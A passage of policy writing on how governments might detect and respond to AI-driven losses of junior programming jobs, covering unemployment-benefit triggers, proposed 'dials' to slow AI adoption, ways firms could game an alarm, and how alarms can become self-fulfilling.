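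Automatic responses save the months that a legislature would spend arguing, but they depend on a good trigger. One American trigger extends unemployment benefits when the unemployment rate reaches 6.5%. The national rate did not reach that level until October 2008, ten months into the recession. A trigger based on the change in unemployment, like Sahm's, would have been met sooner. Under Sahm's plan, payments would continue into a second year only if unemployment had risen by at least two percentage points, and would shrink once unemployment began to fall from its peak.

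The most ambitious response would be to slow the spread of AI. Anthropic asks whether AI companies, working with government, could have "dials" to control the rate of adoption in each sector, much as central banks use interest rates to influence the economy, and whether using them would clearly benefit the public. In the programming case, AI companies might cap the number of agents a software firm can run, or phase in a new model over a year. That could give universities and employers time to redesign junior jobs.

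The comparison with central banks is strained. A central bank has a legal mandate and sets a rate that affects every lender. An AI company that restricted its coding agents would lose customers to rivals, or to models that anyone can download and run. If the leading companies agreed on limits, they could break competition law, so a government would probably have to impose them. Limits would also hold back firms that use agents to do work nobody did before, and if the alarm were false, this harm would bring no benefit. Paying for first jobs is easier to reverse and doesn't require anyone to control who uses AI.

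### When people react to the alarm

Once an alarm has consequences, people have reasons to influence it. If a high share of junior vacancies exempted software firms from a limit on agents, they could relabel ordinary posts as junior or advertise jobs they didn't intend to fill. Payroll records are harder to fake, because a firm would have to pay someone. An AI company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could record its agents' computing under a different budget line. Banks have a similar incentive to arrange their holdings around a stress test, and for years the Federal Reserve kept parts of its models secret to make that harder. Secrecy conflicts with committing to a public rule, but a ministry could publish the rule and have an outside auditor keep a few extra measures secret until the end of the year.

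An alarm can also help cause what it predicts. In September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support, and depositors queued to withdraw their money the next morning. The queues shrank only after the government guaranteed their savings. A public warning that junior programming jobs were disappearing might lead students to avoid the subject and firms to pause recruitment until they saw what their competitors did. The American tests of 2009 suggest announcing support together with the bad news. For sensitive measures, the ministry could alert the benefits agency privately and publish a few weeks later, although a leak before then would do more harm than an open announcement.

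A useful alarm can also look false afterwards. If the ministry subsidises first jobs and graduates keep finding work, critics will say the money was wasted. To check, the ministry could start the subsidy in randomly chosen regions and extend it to the others three months later. If job searches lengthened only in the regions that waited, the alarm was right and the subsidy worked. If they lengthened nowhere, the alarm was probably false.
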